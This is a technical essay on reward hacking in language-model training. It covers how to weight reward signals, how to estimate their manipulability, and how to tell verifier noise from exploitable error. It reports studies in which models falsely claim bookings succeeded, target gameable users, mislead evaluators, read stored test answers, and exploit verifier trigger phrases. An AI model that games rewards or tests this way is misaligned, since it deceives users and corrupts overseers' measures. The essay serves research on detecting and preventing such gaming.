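Regression can't find a weight for a quality that affects none of the signals. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to predict what happens to such qualities. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns, and the reward covers only some of them. Write v for a quality's true weight, meaning how much people value it. The agent acts as if the weight were

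effective weight = λ·(reward weight) + (1 − λ)·v,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives its behaviour instead of what people value. An unmeasured quality has a reward weight of zero. Dividing by v gives the distortion index:

D = λ·(reward weight / v) + (1 − λ).

For any unmeasured quality, D is 1 − λ, the lowest possible value. Wang and Huang prove that such a quality never gets more effort than it would under the true weights, and conclude that unmeasured qualities are neglected most. The table gives an example with λ = 0.5, assuming each quality rises with the square root of the effort put into it.

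| Quality | True weight v | Reward weight | D | Effective weight | Ideal share of effort | Actual share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 78.3% | 54.9% |
| User satisfaction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 19.6% | 44.5% |
| Unmeasured quality | 0.1 | none | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The unmeasured quality gets a quarter of its ideal effort, accuracy gets 70%, and satisfaction gets more than twice its ideal effort. D puts these ratios in the right order, but two further claims in the paper don't hold as stated. One is that a quality with a higher D gets more effort. Satisfaction has a higher D than accuracy here, but accuracy gets more effort because people value it twice as much. The proof works only if all true weights are equal.

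The other claim, that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its D is above 1, makes sense only when the reward weights and the true weights have a common scale, such as each set adding up to 1. For example, doubling both reward weights raises D for accuracy to 1.17, yet accuracy's share of effort falls to 46%.

The most neglected quality is not necessarily the one that matters most. In the example, the effort missing from accuracy reduces value about twelve times as much as the effort missing from the unmeasured quality.

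The fixed budget is a reasonable assumption for an assistant with a length limit, where a sentence of reassurance leaves less room for a warning. It is less reasonable for a habit that a trained model learns once and then applies with little effort, such as closing files in its code. Even without a budget, the agent in this model would neglect the unmeasured quality, because the definition of the effective weight assumes that the reward replaces part of the agent's existing tendency towards good work. If training added to that tendency instead, and each quality had its own supply of effort, the agent would not neglect either quality.

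The assumption that qualities are separable is stronger. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on one quality can improve a related, unmeasured one. If a tenth of the accuracy achieved also counted towards the unmeasured quality, that quality would reach 63% of its ideal level instead of 50%. Such effort can also harm the unmeasured quality, as with the teachers whose drilling made it harder to teach thinking.

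Developers also rarely know the true weights. If people valued accuracy at 0.4 and satisfaction at 0.5, D would be 1.0 for accuracy and 1.1 for satisfaction, and the predicted flattery would almost disappear. The figure of 0.5 for the unmeasured quality wouldn't change, so the warning about unmeasured qualities is more robust than the predictions about measured ones. The paper reports no experiments that test the warning or the predictions.

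Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, since each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own test. Ten tools have 45 pairs and twenty have 190. A single test of the finished task can cover many interactions at once, because a bad interaction that makes the task fail lowers the reward. Wang and Huang argue that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but the weighted sum in their own model is also a single score. The more serious weakness of such a test is that it can miss damage that leaves the final result intact, such as a deleted backup. Developers can look for such damage by listing the qualities they care about, including those that no signal covers, and having the trusted check score each one before and after a trial period of training.

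### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model

Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on a public benchmark may not be a good substitute for this work. In an early study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small T5 language models on reward models of varying accuracy and got the best results from the moderately accurate ones. But they used other reward models to grade the results, and on relevance the grader was right only 69.6% of the time, barely more than the most accurate reward model they tested (69%).

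Later work gives a clearer explanation. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, whereas b also depends on how much higher it is. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each of their five reward models, and with a sixth altered to rank every pair correctly while barely separating the scores. After one pass through the prompts, real improvement had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset, 0.83 with the variance of scores within prompts, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The altered reward model partly explains the negative correlation, and the researchers don't claim that accuracy is harmful in general.

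Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 publicly available reward models to train four language models of one to three billion parameters, with three runs for each combination. The rank correlation between accuracy and real improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that many errors are harmless because they concern answers that the model almost never writes, or that score below average anyway. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, by keeping the model from converging on it. Adjusting accuracy for this usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4. Their argument also applies to b, which averages over all the answers in the sample and so counts harmless errors like any others.

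Other results are more favourable to benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.87, across 113 reward models, between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answer it selected from 16. In 17 reinforcement learning runs, however, the score was mainly useful for identifying poor reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some top scorers did badly, mainly when they were built from a different starting checkpoint than the model being trained. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for a Tulu 3 model, although both descend from the same base model.

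The strongest positive result comes from verifiers. *PRIME* (2026) reports that a verifier's accuracy on mathematics and engineering problems explained 94% of the variation in results among trained models with 8 billion parameters and 92% among those with 14 billion. Correctness is easier to define in these fields than in open conversation, which may explain much of the contrast.

How well a benchmark predicts training results also depends on what it checks. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts. Accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.37 with results after training, compared with 0.95 for a score that also required sound reasons. However, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, also claims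 to predict training results better than other benchmarks. On this evidence, a benchmark is useful for rejecting bad reward models, but developers still have to estimate b on their own model's answers.

### Errors in the trusted check

The trusted check is itself only a proxy, as are the checks used in the research. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for human preferences, and Landesberg concedes that the reference labels are proxies too. Human judgment isn't a definitive check either. Where both reward models in the study by Revel and colleagues disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both reward models agreed with it. The three models may share a mistake, but the researchers also traced part of the disagreement to ambiguous data.

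How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If the engineer is merely inconsistent, every b shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose two engineers score the same answers independently and their scores have a within-prompt correlation of 0.7. The estimates for the tests and the reward model are then 0.56 and 0.70 instead of 0.8 and 1.0. Their ratio is unchanged, and dividing by 0.7 restores the original values.

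An error that the check shares with one of the signals is worse. Suppose a confident tone impresses the engineer half as much as an equal improvement in quality, and raises the reward model's score by 0.8 per unit. Suppose also that tone varies as much as quality and independently of it. The estimate then becomes 1.12 for the reward model and 0.64 for the tests, so the reward model's weight relative to the tests is 40% too high. Checking more answers would not correct this error, and would make developers more confident in the wrong figure.

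The check therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but its mistakes should be unrelated to those of the signals. An engineer who runs the code on real data is a better check than another person who reads the same answer and forms an impression. Developers can also repeat the estimate with a second check that has different weaknesses. Shang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced ArmoRM with another reward model, and then with a GPT judge, and found much the same pattern. Keeping the check out of the reward also matters, because then training doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting the check's mistakes.

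## Measuring how far the model can manipulate each signal

A sample of existing answers can show how faithful a signal is, but it shows little about how easily the model can manipulate that signal. The model wrote those answers before it was trained to raise the signal, so they contain few of the habits that such training would encourage. A reward model may agree closely with the engineer on a thousand such answers and still be easy to game.

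*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with university admissions. Past records might show that good school grades predict success at university, and that so does having parents who drive an expensive car to the visit day. The records alone can't show that only the grades contribute to success. The difference appears once the university starts to reward one of these features. Rewarding grades leads students to work harder at school and do better later, while rewarding cars leads families to rent expensive ones, which weakens the correlation between cars and success.

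This example comes from strategic classification, which studies prediction rules when people can change their data in response. Bechavod and colleagues prove that a university can find the features that matter by regularly refitting its rule to new data, but only if applicants make real changes, such as studying. Cheating on an exam doesn't add to a student's knowledge. Because training produces both real improvement and gaming, developers need the trusted check to tell them apart.

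### Testing one signal at a time

The easiest test requires no training. For each signal, developers list what the model can see of the scorer, which of the scorer's inputs it can change, and what the scorer can't observe. In the running example, the main question about the hidden tests is whether the assistant's code runs on a machine that also stores the tests or their expected results. The reward model reads only the text of an answer, so the assistant can influence it only through wording. Users see the answer but not the commands that the assistant ran, and they often tell it a lot about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general,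 whereas it can learn different tricks for different users.

The next test is to optimise against one signal alone. In its simplest form, the model writes n answers to each prompt and the developers pick the one with the highest score. They compare that answer's score and real quality with the averages for the prompt. They should score the chosen answer a second time, so that a lucky first score doesn't count as gaming. This version of the test takes little computing, but it finds only the gaming that the model already produces. If a trick occurs in one answer in 1,000, a set of 16 answers contains it only 1.6% of the time.

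A short training run with all the weight on one signal is more revealing, because training makes successful tricks more common. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) proposes a similar experiment for decisions about people. The decision-maker publishes one rule for each feature, applies each rule to a different part of the population, and observes how people respond and how their real outcomes change. Bechavod and colleagues doubt that a bank would ignore most of an applicant's data just to learn which features matter. Developers avoid this problem because they can train a copy of the model and then discard it.

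In the model that Shavit and colleagues use, the effects of separate rules add up, so trials with single features are enough to predict the effect of any combination. The effects of training signals may not add up this way. For example, if the same flattery raises both the reward model's score and users' ratings, training on both signals may produce more flattery than training on either alone, so the intended combination is worth testing too.

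Developers should then repeat the tests with a stronger model, since a weak model's failure to find an exploit is poor evidence that none exists. They can also tell the stronger model to get the highest score it can. A single model may also change a lot during training. The later of the two o3 checkpoints responded far more strongly than the earlier one to what it believed about its grader. Developers should therefore treat an estimate of m as a minimum for later models.

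### From the gap to an estimate of m

Let ΔS be the rise in the signal during a short run on that signal alone, and ΔQ the rise in the trusted check. Better work accounts for b·ΔQ of the rise in the signal. The rest is the gap:

gap = ΔS − b·ΔQ.

In the economic model behind the formula for the weights, a model that trains on one signal with weight w does w·b units of real work and w·m units of gaming. So ΔQ is w·b, and the gap is m times w·m, or w·m². Dividing one by the other removes w:

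gap / ΔQ = m² / b, which means that m = √(b · gap / ΔQ).

With a weight of 0.5, short runs on the three signals of the running example would give these results:

| Signal | b | Rise in the signal (ΔS) | Rise in the trusted check (ΔQ) | Gap | Estimate of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden tests | 0.8 | 0.365 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.3 |
| B, reward model | 1.0 | 0.820 | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.8 |
| C, users' thumbs | 0.7 | 0.965 | 0.35 | 0.720 | 1.2 |

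Of all the signals, users' ratings rise the most when the assistant trains on them, but training on them improves real quality the least. A developer who watched only the signals would conclude that the assistant learns best from users.

The estimate is least certain for the signals that are hardest to game, because their gap is the difference between two similar numbers. If b for the tests were 0.7 instead of 0.8, m for the same run would be 0.39 instead of 0.30. An equal error in b for the reward model would change its m by only 0.02.

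The formula also gives a usable value only when real quality rises. If ΔQ is zero or negative, developers can only compare the gaps that different signals show after the same amount of movement, measured by KL divergence. A signal that rises while quality does not improve is a poor candidate for a large weight anyway.

### Users and paid evaluators

In 2024, Williams and colleagues effectively ran this test on user ratings, with other language models playing the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training, for several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations involved personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics, and the simulated users often rewarded answers that harmed or misled them. For example, they couldn't see that a booking had failed, and disliked being told. The model behaved well in nearly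 all cases at the start, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour, including falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then reduced the share of gameable users (those who would reward harmful answers) to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. This gaming is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 users would contain two gameable ones on average, and none 13% of the time. Even if the model raised gameable users' ratings by a full point, the average rating across all users would rise by only 0.02. It is therefore safer to estimate m separately for groups of users who are likely to differ.

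Existing benchmarks were a poor substitute for such a test. Training on user feedback often had no effect on scores for toxicity or sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

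These experiments don't show how many real users are gameable, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The 2025 cases with real users, Meta's goodbyes and possibly GPT-4o's flattery, were milder.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could lead a model to mislead evaluators who had a financial reason to check carefully. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward model or similar stand-in for human opinion.) One 7-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups received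 bonuses for accuracy and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
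| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the rise in approval widened the gap between approval and correctness. The reward came from a reward model or simple tests, not from the evaluators, which means the gaming also carried over to people who had played no part in the training.

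The evaluators, however, were already close to guessing before any training. More than 40% of their verdicts were wrong, and coin tosses would get 50% wrong. The study is therefore strong evidence about hurried checks of difficult work, but an engineer with half an hour and a computer would probably be harder to mislead.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had identified planted flaws almost perfectly in earlier work. On these models it did no better than chance, so it could not have substituted for the comparison with correct answers.

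### Judge models and code tests

A model can learn harmful behaviour that a judge model overlooks, even though the judge doesn't get tired or run out of time. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which judges were more likely to miss. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that had passed the judge. Measuring the judge's accuracy on ordinary harmful answers would not have revealed either problem.

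*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt-writing for legal review, contract analysis and code assessment. In one early prototype, an optimising program rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to those of experts. The program replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies contained no ratings and the test software recorded a 3 out of 5 for every quality. Because 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's original 4s and 5s, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software accepted the ruined prompt as an improvement. Developers can check for this kind of fault before training by using each signal to score blank, broken and off-topic answers.

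Improving the judge's instructions didn't solve the wider problem. Rewriting the rubric over six rounds brought diminishing returns, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output.

A model can't persuade code tests or other verifiers, but it may find the answers or exploit what the tests leave out. Agents in Wahi's systems had a true pass rate of 68% but reached 100% by reading answers stored in their working environment. Writing more tests would not have closed the gap, because it came from access to the answers. Wahi's later design runs the tests in an isolated environment. Access remains a concern with stronger models. METR, for example, caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to extract information about a hidden test suite.

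The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues illustrates the other weakness. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, although the full set had 34 on average. After training, people approved of the model's programs more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to pass every test. More thorough tests would have helped. How far a model can manipulate a verifier depends on the verifier's coverage and on where it runs, so a developer who changes either one needs a new estimate of m.

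Wahi also suggests planting canary cases, which no honest answer can pass, so a system that passes them has probably cheated. The share of canaries it passes measures manipulation directly and doesn't require an expert's time, but it only detects tricks that also work on the canaries, such as copying a stored answer.

This evidence shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Wahi's test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most results come from single runs, and the optimiser changed prompts instead of training a model. None of the three studies applied the same amount of optimisation to users, paid evaluators, judges and tests, so we can't use their results to rank the four kinds of signal.

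### Why the best weight looks too low afterwards

Once a signal has a weight, developers might collect fresh data, see how well the signal now predicts quality, and adjust the weight to match. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this usually leaves the weight too high. They consider a decision-maker, such as a search engine ranking websites, who sees a score x and wants a decision y to match each agent's true quality η. The rule is y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight. Agents want a high y, so they raise their scores:

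x = η + mβγ.

Here γ is an agent's ability to game, and m is how easily agents in general can raise the score. The gaming term includes β because agents game more when the score counts for more. Suppose that quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, with variances ση² and σγ², and that the constant β₀ absorbs the averages. Substituting x into the rule gives an error with two parts, (β − 1)·η and mβ²γ. The average squared error, as a share of ση², is then

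loss = (1 − β)² + kβ⁴, with k = m²σγ²/ση².

The first part falls as the rule gives more weight to quality, and the second rises because the rule also gives more weight to gaming. The exponent is 4 because β both encourages agents to game and passes their gaming on to the decision.

A naive decision-maker fits the rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game. The score then equals quality, so the weight is 1. After the agents react, a new regression of quality on the score has the slope 1/(1 + kβ²). Refitting stops changing the weight when this slope equals β, that is, when

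β + kβ³ = 1.

To find the best weight, set the derivative of the loss to zero: −2(1 − β) + 4kβ³ = 0, or

β + 2kβ³ = 1.

The extra factor of 2 is there because a regression takes the gaming in its data as given, while the best weight allows for the gaming that the weight itself causes. For k = 1, the results are:

| Policy | Weight | Loss | Weight that a new regression would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
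| Naive | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Refitted | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Best, if the decision-maker commits to it | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

The naive rule does no better than ignoring the score altogether, which also gives a loss of 1.00.

At the best weight of 0.59, agents game less and the score becomes more reliable, so the new data seem to justify a weight of 0.74. Moving to 0.74 would reduce the loss from 0.29 to 0.26 if agents didn't change their behavior, but they would respond by gaming more, and the loss would rise to 0.37. The decision-maker therefore has to commit to 0.59, even though it will always look too low in the data collected at that weight.

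The improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is small compared with the one from 1.00 to 0.32. Frankel and Kartik prove that, with uncorrelated types, the best weight is always more than 79% of the refitted one. So most of the benefit comes from allowing for manipulation at all. But refitting can be much worse before it settles, and if k is above 4 it doesn't normally settle. With k = 10, repeated refitting ends up alternating between weights of about 0.89 and 0.11, while the best weight is 0.32.

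The result also depends on which agents are better at gaming. If low-quality agents are better at it, gaming narrows the differences between scores. When manipulation is slight, the best weight can then be above 1, because a larger weight widens those differences again.

### Several features, and when to drop one

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends this analysis to several features that agents can game separately. Let quality have a variance of 1, and let feature j have errors with variance u_j and gaming ability with variance t_j, all independent. Refitting then settles where, for every feature,

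1 − (sum of all weights) = u_j·β_j + t_j·β_j³,

and the best committed weights satisfy the same equations with 2t_j in place of t_j.

If two features have equal errors (u = 1) but gaming ability varies twice as widely on the second, t is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Without gaming, each would get a weight of 0.33. Refitting leads to weights of 0.34 and 0.28. The best weights are 0.33 and 0.26, which still give the second feature 44% of the total. This penalty is much milder than the one in the formula for the weights, where the loss from gaming grows with the square of a signal's weight. Here it grows with the fourth power, which adds little loss when weights are small.

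A regression on the resulting data would raise the second weight from 0.26 to 0.29 and hardly change the first, so the more manipulable feature looks more undervalued. Ball shows that, other things being equal, features with smaller errors also look more undervalued, because they get larger weights, which encourage more gaming.

Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Feature Selection* that manipulability alone is also a poor reason to drop a feature. Their example is Medicare Advantage, an American programme that pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, which encourages insurers to report more of them. The agency in charge has responded partly by removing some diagnoses, such as angina, from its payment formula. Kaur and colleagues find that a highly manipulable feature can be worth keeping if it predicts well and the other features are about as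 easy to manipulate, because shrinking all the weights together then limits the gaming. Dropping it makes more sense when a less manipulable feature carries much the same information. The formula for the weights gave a similar result when gaming did harm, dropping the reward model on code but not on advice.

Their estimates of the loss are harder to apply to training. All insurers in their model respond alike, so gaming adds the same amount to every prediction, and the loss arises because the payment formula doesn't subtract that amount. In GRPO, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out.

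### From many agents to one model

The emphasis is the opposite in Frankel and Kartik and in Ball, where losses arise because agents differ in their ability to game the rule. If every agent gamed it equally, the rule's constant term would cancel the effect. Training involves a single model that changes over time. The nearest equivalent to differences between agents is that some answers to a prompt contain more flattery than others, which can put a worse answer ahead of a better one.

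The comparison breaks down as training proceeds. If a share p of answers contains flattery, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when flattery is rare, highest when half the answers contain it, and zero when all of them do. Flattery then no longer distorts the ranking of answers, so by Frankel and Kartik's measure there is no longer a problem. But users are getting flattery in every reply, and developers want better answers as well as an accurate ranking.

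Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that other aims would change the best weight. A decision-maker who wants to reduce gaming for its own sake should lower it further, and one who values the effort that the score encourages should raise it. Both considerations apply to training, so developers can't set the weight from k alone. The warning about refitting applies more directly, because a model in training also games a signal more when its weight is higher, so a signal may look reliable only because its present weight is low.

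## Telling noise that averages out from error the model can exploit

The formula for the weights still requires a value for the noise in each signal, σ². A signal's disagreement with the trusted check combines random noise, which averages out over many samples and only slows training, with fixed error, which the model can learn to exploit. The estimate of σ² should include only the random noise.

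Training alone cannot distinguish noise that averages out from error the model can exploit. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO and several related methods all raise the probability of answers that the scorer labels correct. If the scorer keeps passing the same kind of wrong answer, producing that kind of answer becomes part of the objective.

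### Rescoring the same answers

Developers can separate the noise from the fixed error by scoring each answer in the sample twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the noise variance, σ². They then compare a single score for each answer with the score predicted from the trusted check, which is b times real quality. The variance of these differences includes both the noise and the fixed error, so subtracting σ² leaves the variance of the fixed error.

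Suppose the disagreement for a judge model has a variance of 0.50, and the average squared difference between repeats is 0.30. Then σ² is 0.15 and the fixed error 0.35. Averaging four scorings per answer would reduce the disagreement from 0.50 to 0.39, but no number of repeats would bring it below 0.35. (If the engineer behind the trusted check is inconsistent, that adds to the disagreement too, and developers should subtract it.)

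Judge models share mistakes, so asking several of them is not a substitute for repeated scoring. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an estimate that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. If the judges' scores are simply averaged, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

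A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so rescoring gives a σ² of zero and attributes all its disagreement to fixed error. But some of that error isn't exploitable. The reward model may overrate one answer because of an odd phrase that never appears again, and over thousands of answers such errors average out as noise does. The figure of 0.10 for the reward model in the running example must represent errors of this kind. Developers can look for the exploitable part by testing whether length, opening words or formatting predict the disagreement. The trained model may still exploit a feature that nobody thought to test, so the short training runs on single signals are still necessary.

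Differences in how users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noise only while the model can't tell the users apart. Once it can, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, it can exploit errors in some users' ratings.

### A verifier with known error rates

Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 20% of good ones, whatever their style. A good answer earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.1, so the gap between them is

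J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7,

compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simplified version of GRPO and find that training still moves towards good answers whenever J is above zero, but takes about 1/J times as many steps. Here that is 1.43 times as many. Their basic calculation ignores the luck involved in sampling only a few answers per prompt. Keeping that luck equally small relative to the progress requires 1.43 times as many answers per step as well, so the total is 1/0.7², or about twice as many answers. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

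Real verifiers vary widely in J. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

Now suppose the average error rates are the same, but one recognisable kind of bad answer, code with special cases for likely test inputs, passes 95% of the time. If this kind makes up 5% of bad answers and the rest pass 5.5% of the time, bad answers still pass 10% of the time on average. The table uses the exponential formula from the discussion of KL penalties and starts with half of all answers good. A higher 1/c means a weaker penalty, so training can move the model further.

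| 1/c | Good answers | Special-cased answers | Average reward | Share of bad answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.45 | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 9% | 0.80 | 79% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.83 | 95% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0.88 | 95% |
| 40 | 5% | 95% | 0.94 | 95% |

Real quality improves at first, because good and special-cased answers both displace ordinary bad ones. But a special-cased answer earns 0.95 and a good one only 0.80, so special-cased answers eventually displace the good ones too. Quality starts to decline when 80% of bad answers pass, because J is then zero, yet the reward rises throughout. A developer who measured J only before training would have found 0.7 and expected at worst a delay.

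Developers who know the error rates can try to correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − 0.1) / 0.7

in this example, so a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they should. (They apply the correction after GRPO has standardised the scores within each group, a step that would otherwise cancel it.) The method assumes that errors don't depend on an answer's content. It stretches every gap by the same factor, so the special-cased answers' lead over good ones grows from 0.15 to 0.21, and training still goes the wrong way. Cai and colleagues got good results even with some errors that broke their assumption, but Gupta and Joshi found no test of the correction against an error that the model could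 learn to trigger.

### The cost of selection

Random errors also make the highest-scoring answers look better than they are. Suppose the real quality of 16 answers to a prompt and the noise in their scores are both normally distributed with a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which makes that answer appear 2.5 units better than average. Noise accounts for half of the variance in the scores and therefore half of that lead, so the answer is really 1.25 units better on average.

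Choosing with a perfect signal would have given an answer 1.77 units better than average, so noise removes about 30% of the possible gain. Averaging four scores for every answer would raise the real gain to 1.58.

A fixed error of the same size gives the same figures of 2.5 and 1.25 at first. When developers rescore the chosen answers, however, the second score averages 1.25 if the error is random and is 2.5 again if it is fixed. Similarly, random error raises scores for different features from one training batch to the next, while a fixed error keeps raising scores for the same ones.

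### Experiments with unreliable verifiers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always check the answer, and built specific errors into the verifier. The table gives the share of new problems that the trained models solved on the first attempt.

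| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passed half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Failed half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Failed right answers that used a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passed answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passed any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
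| Passed any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models could usually learn to avoid a recurring wrong rejection. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Recurring wrong passes did far more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the models put it in front of mostly sound working, and once nearly every answer passed, they had little left to learn from. When "python" triggered them, the models wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

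The damage depended on how often the rewarded phrase appeared at the start of training and on whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. In OLMo, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, mostly worse than average ones, and rewarding it cut the true success rate to 2%. "Let me verify" was as strongly associated with worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of all answers. It died out during training, and the success rate reached 89%. Rarer phrases could still do harm if they accompanied right answers. The models learned to use them, and progress then stalled.

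More training couldn't fix these problems, but using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the stalling. Preventing the collapse with "python" required the perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model generally kept producing the phrase.

These errors were artificial, but models have also found natural ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge model overrated openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Incomplete code tests did less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). They inflated the reward during training, but wrong passes didn't become more common and performance on held-out problems hardly changed. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that developers could have identified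 in advance from the tests. A few tasks can therefore need better tests even when the average result is good.

The evidence on purely random errors is less consistent than the theory suggests. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and their Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4. In another set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this inconsistency to limits on training, because slower learning can also mean a worse final model when there is a fixed number of steps or a KL penalty. They also point out that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so nobody knows how far the reassuring results extend to other models.

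Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. They called noisy data destructive, the opposite of Lv and colleagues' conclusion. But a model's typical mistakes recur, so these wrong labels were closer to a fixed error than to noise.

### Learning from random rewards

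A reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from it. Yet when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same training did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

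Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a word's probability, typically to 20% of its current value in either direction. A word with a probability of 50% can move to between 40% and 60%. A word at 90% cannot reach its upper limit of 108%, so the rule limits only decreases. As a result, random rewards tend to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write, which for this model included useful reasoning in code.

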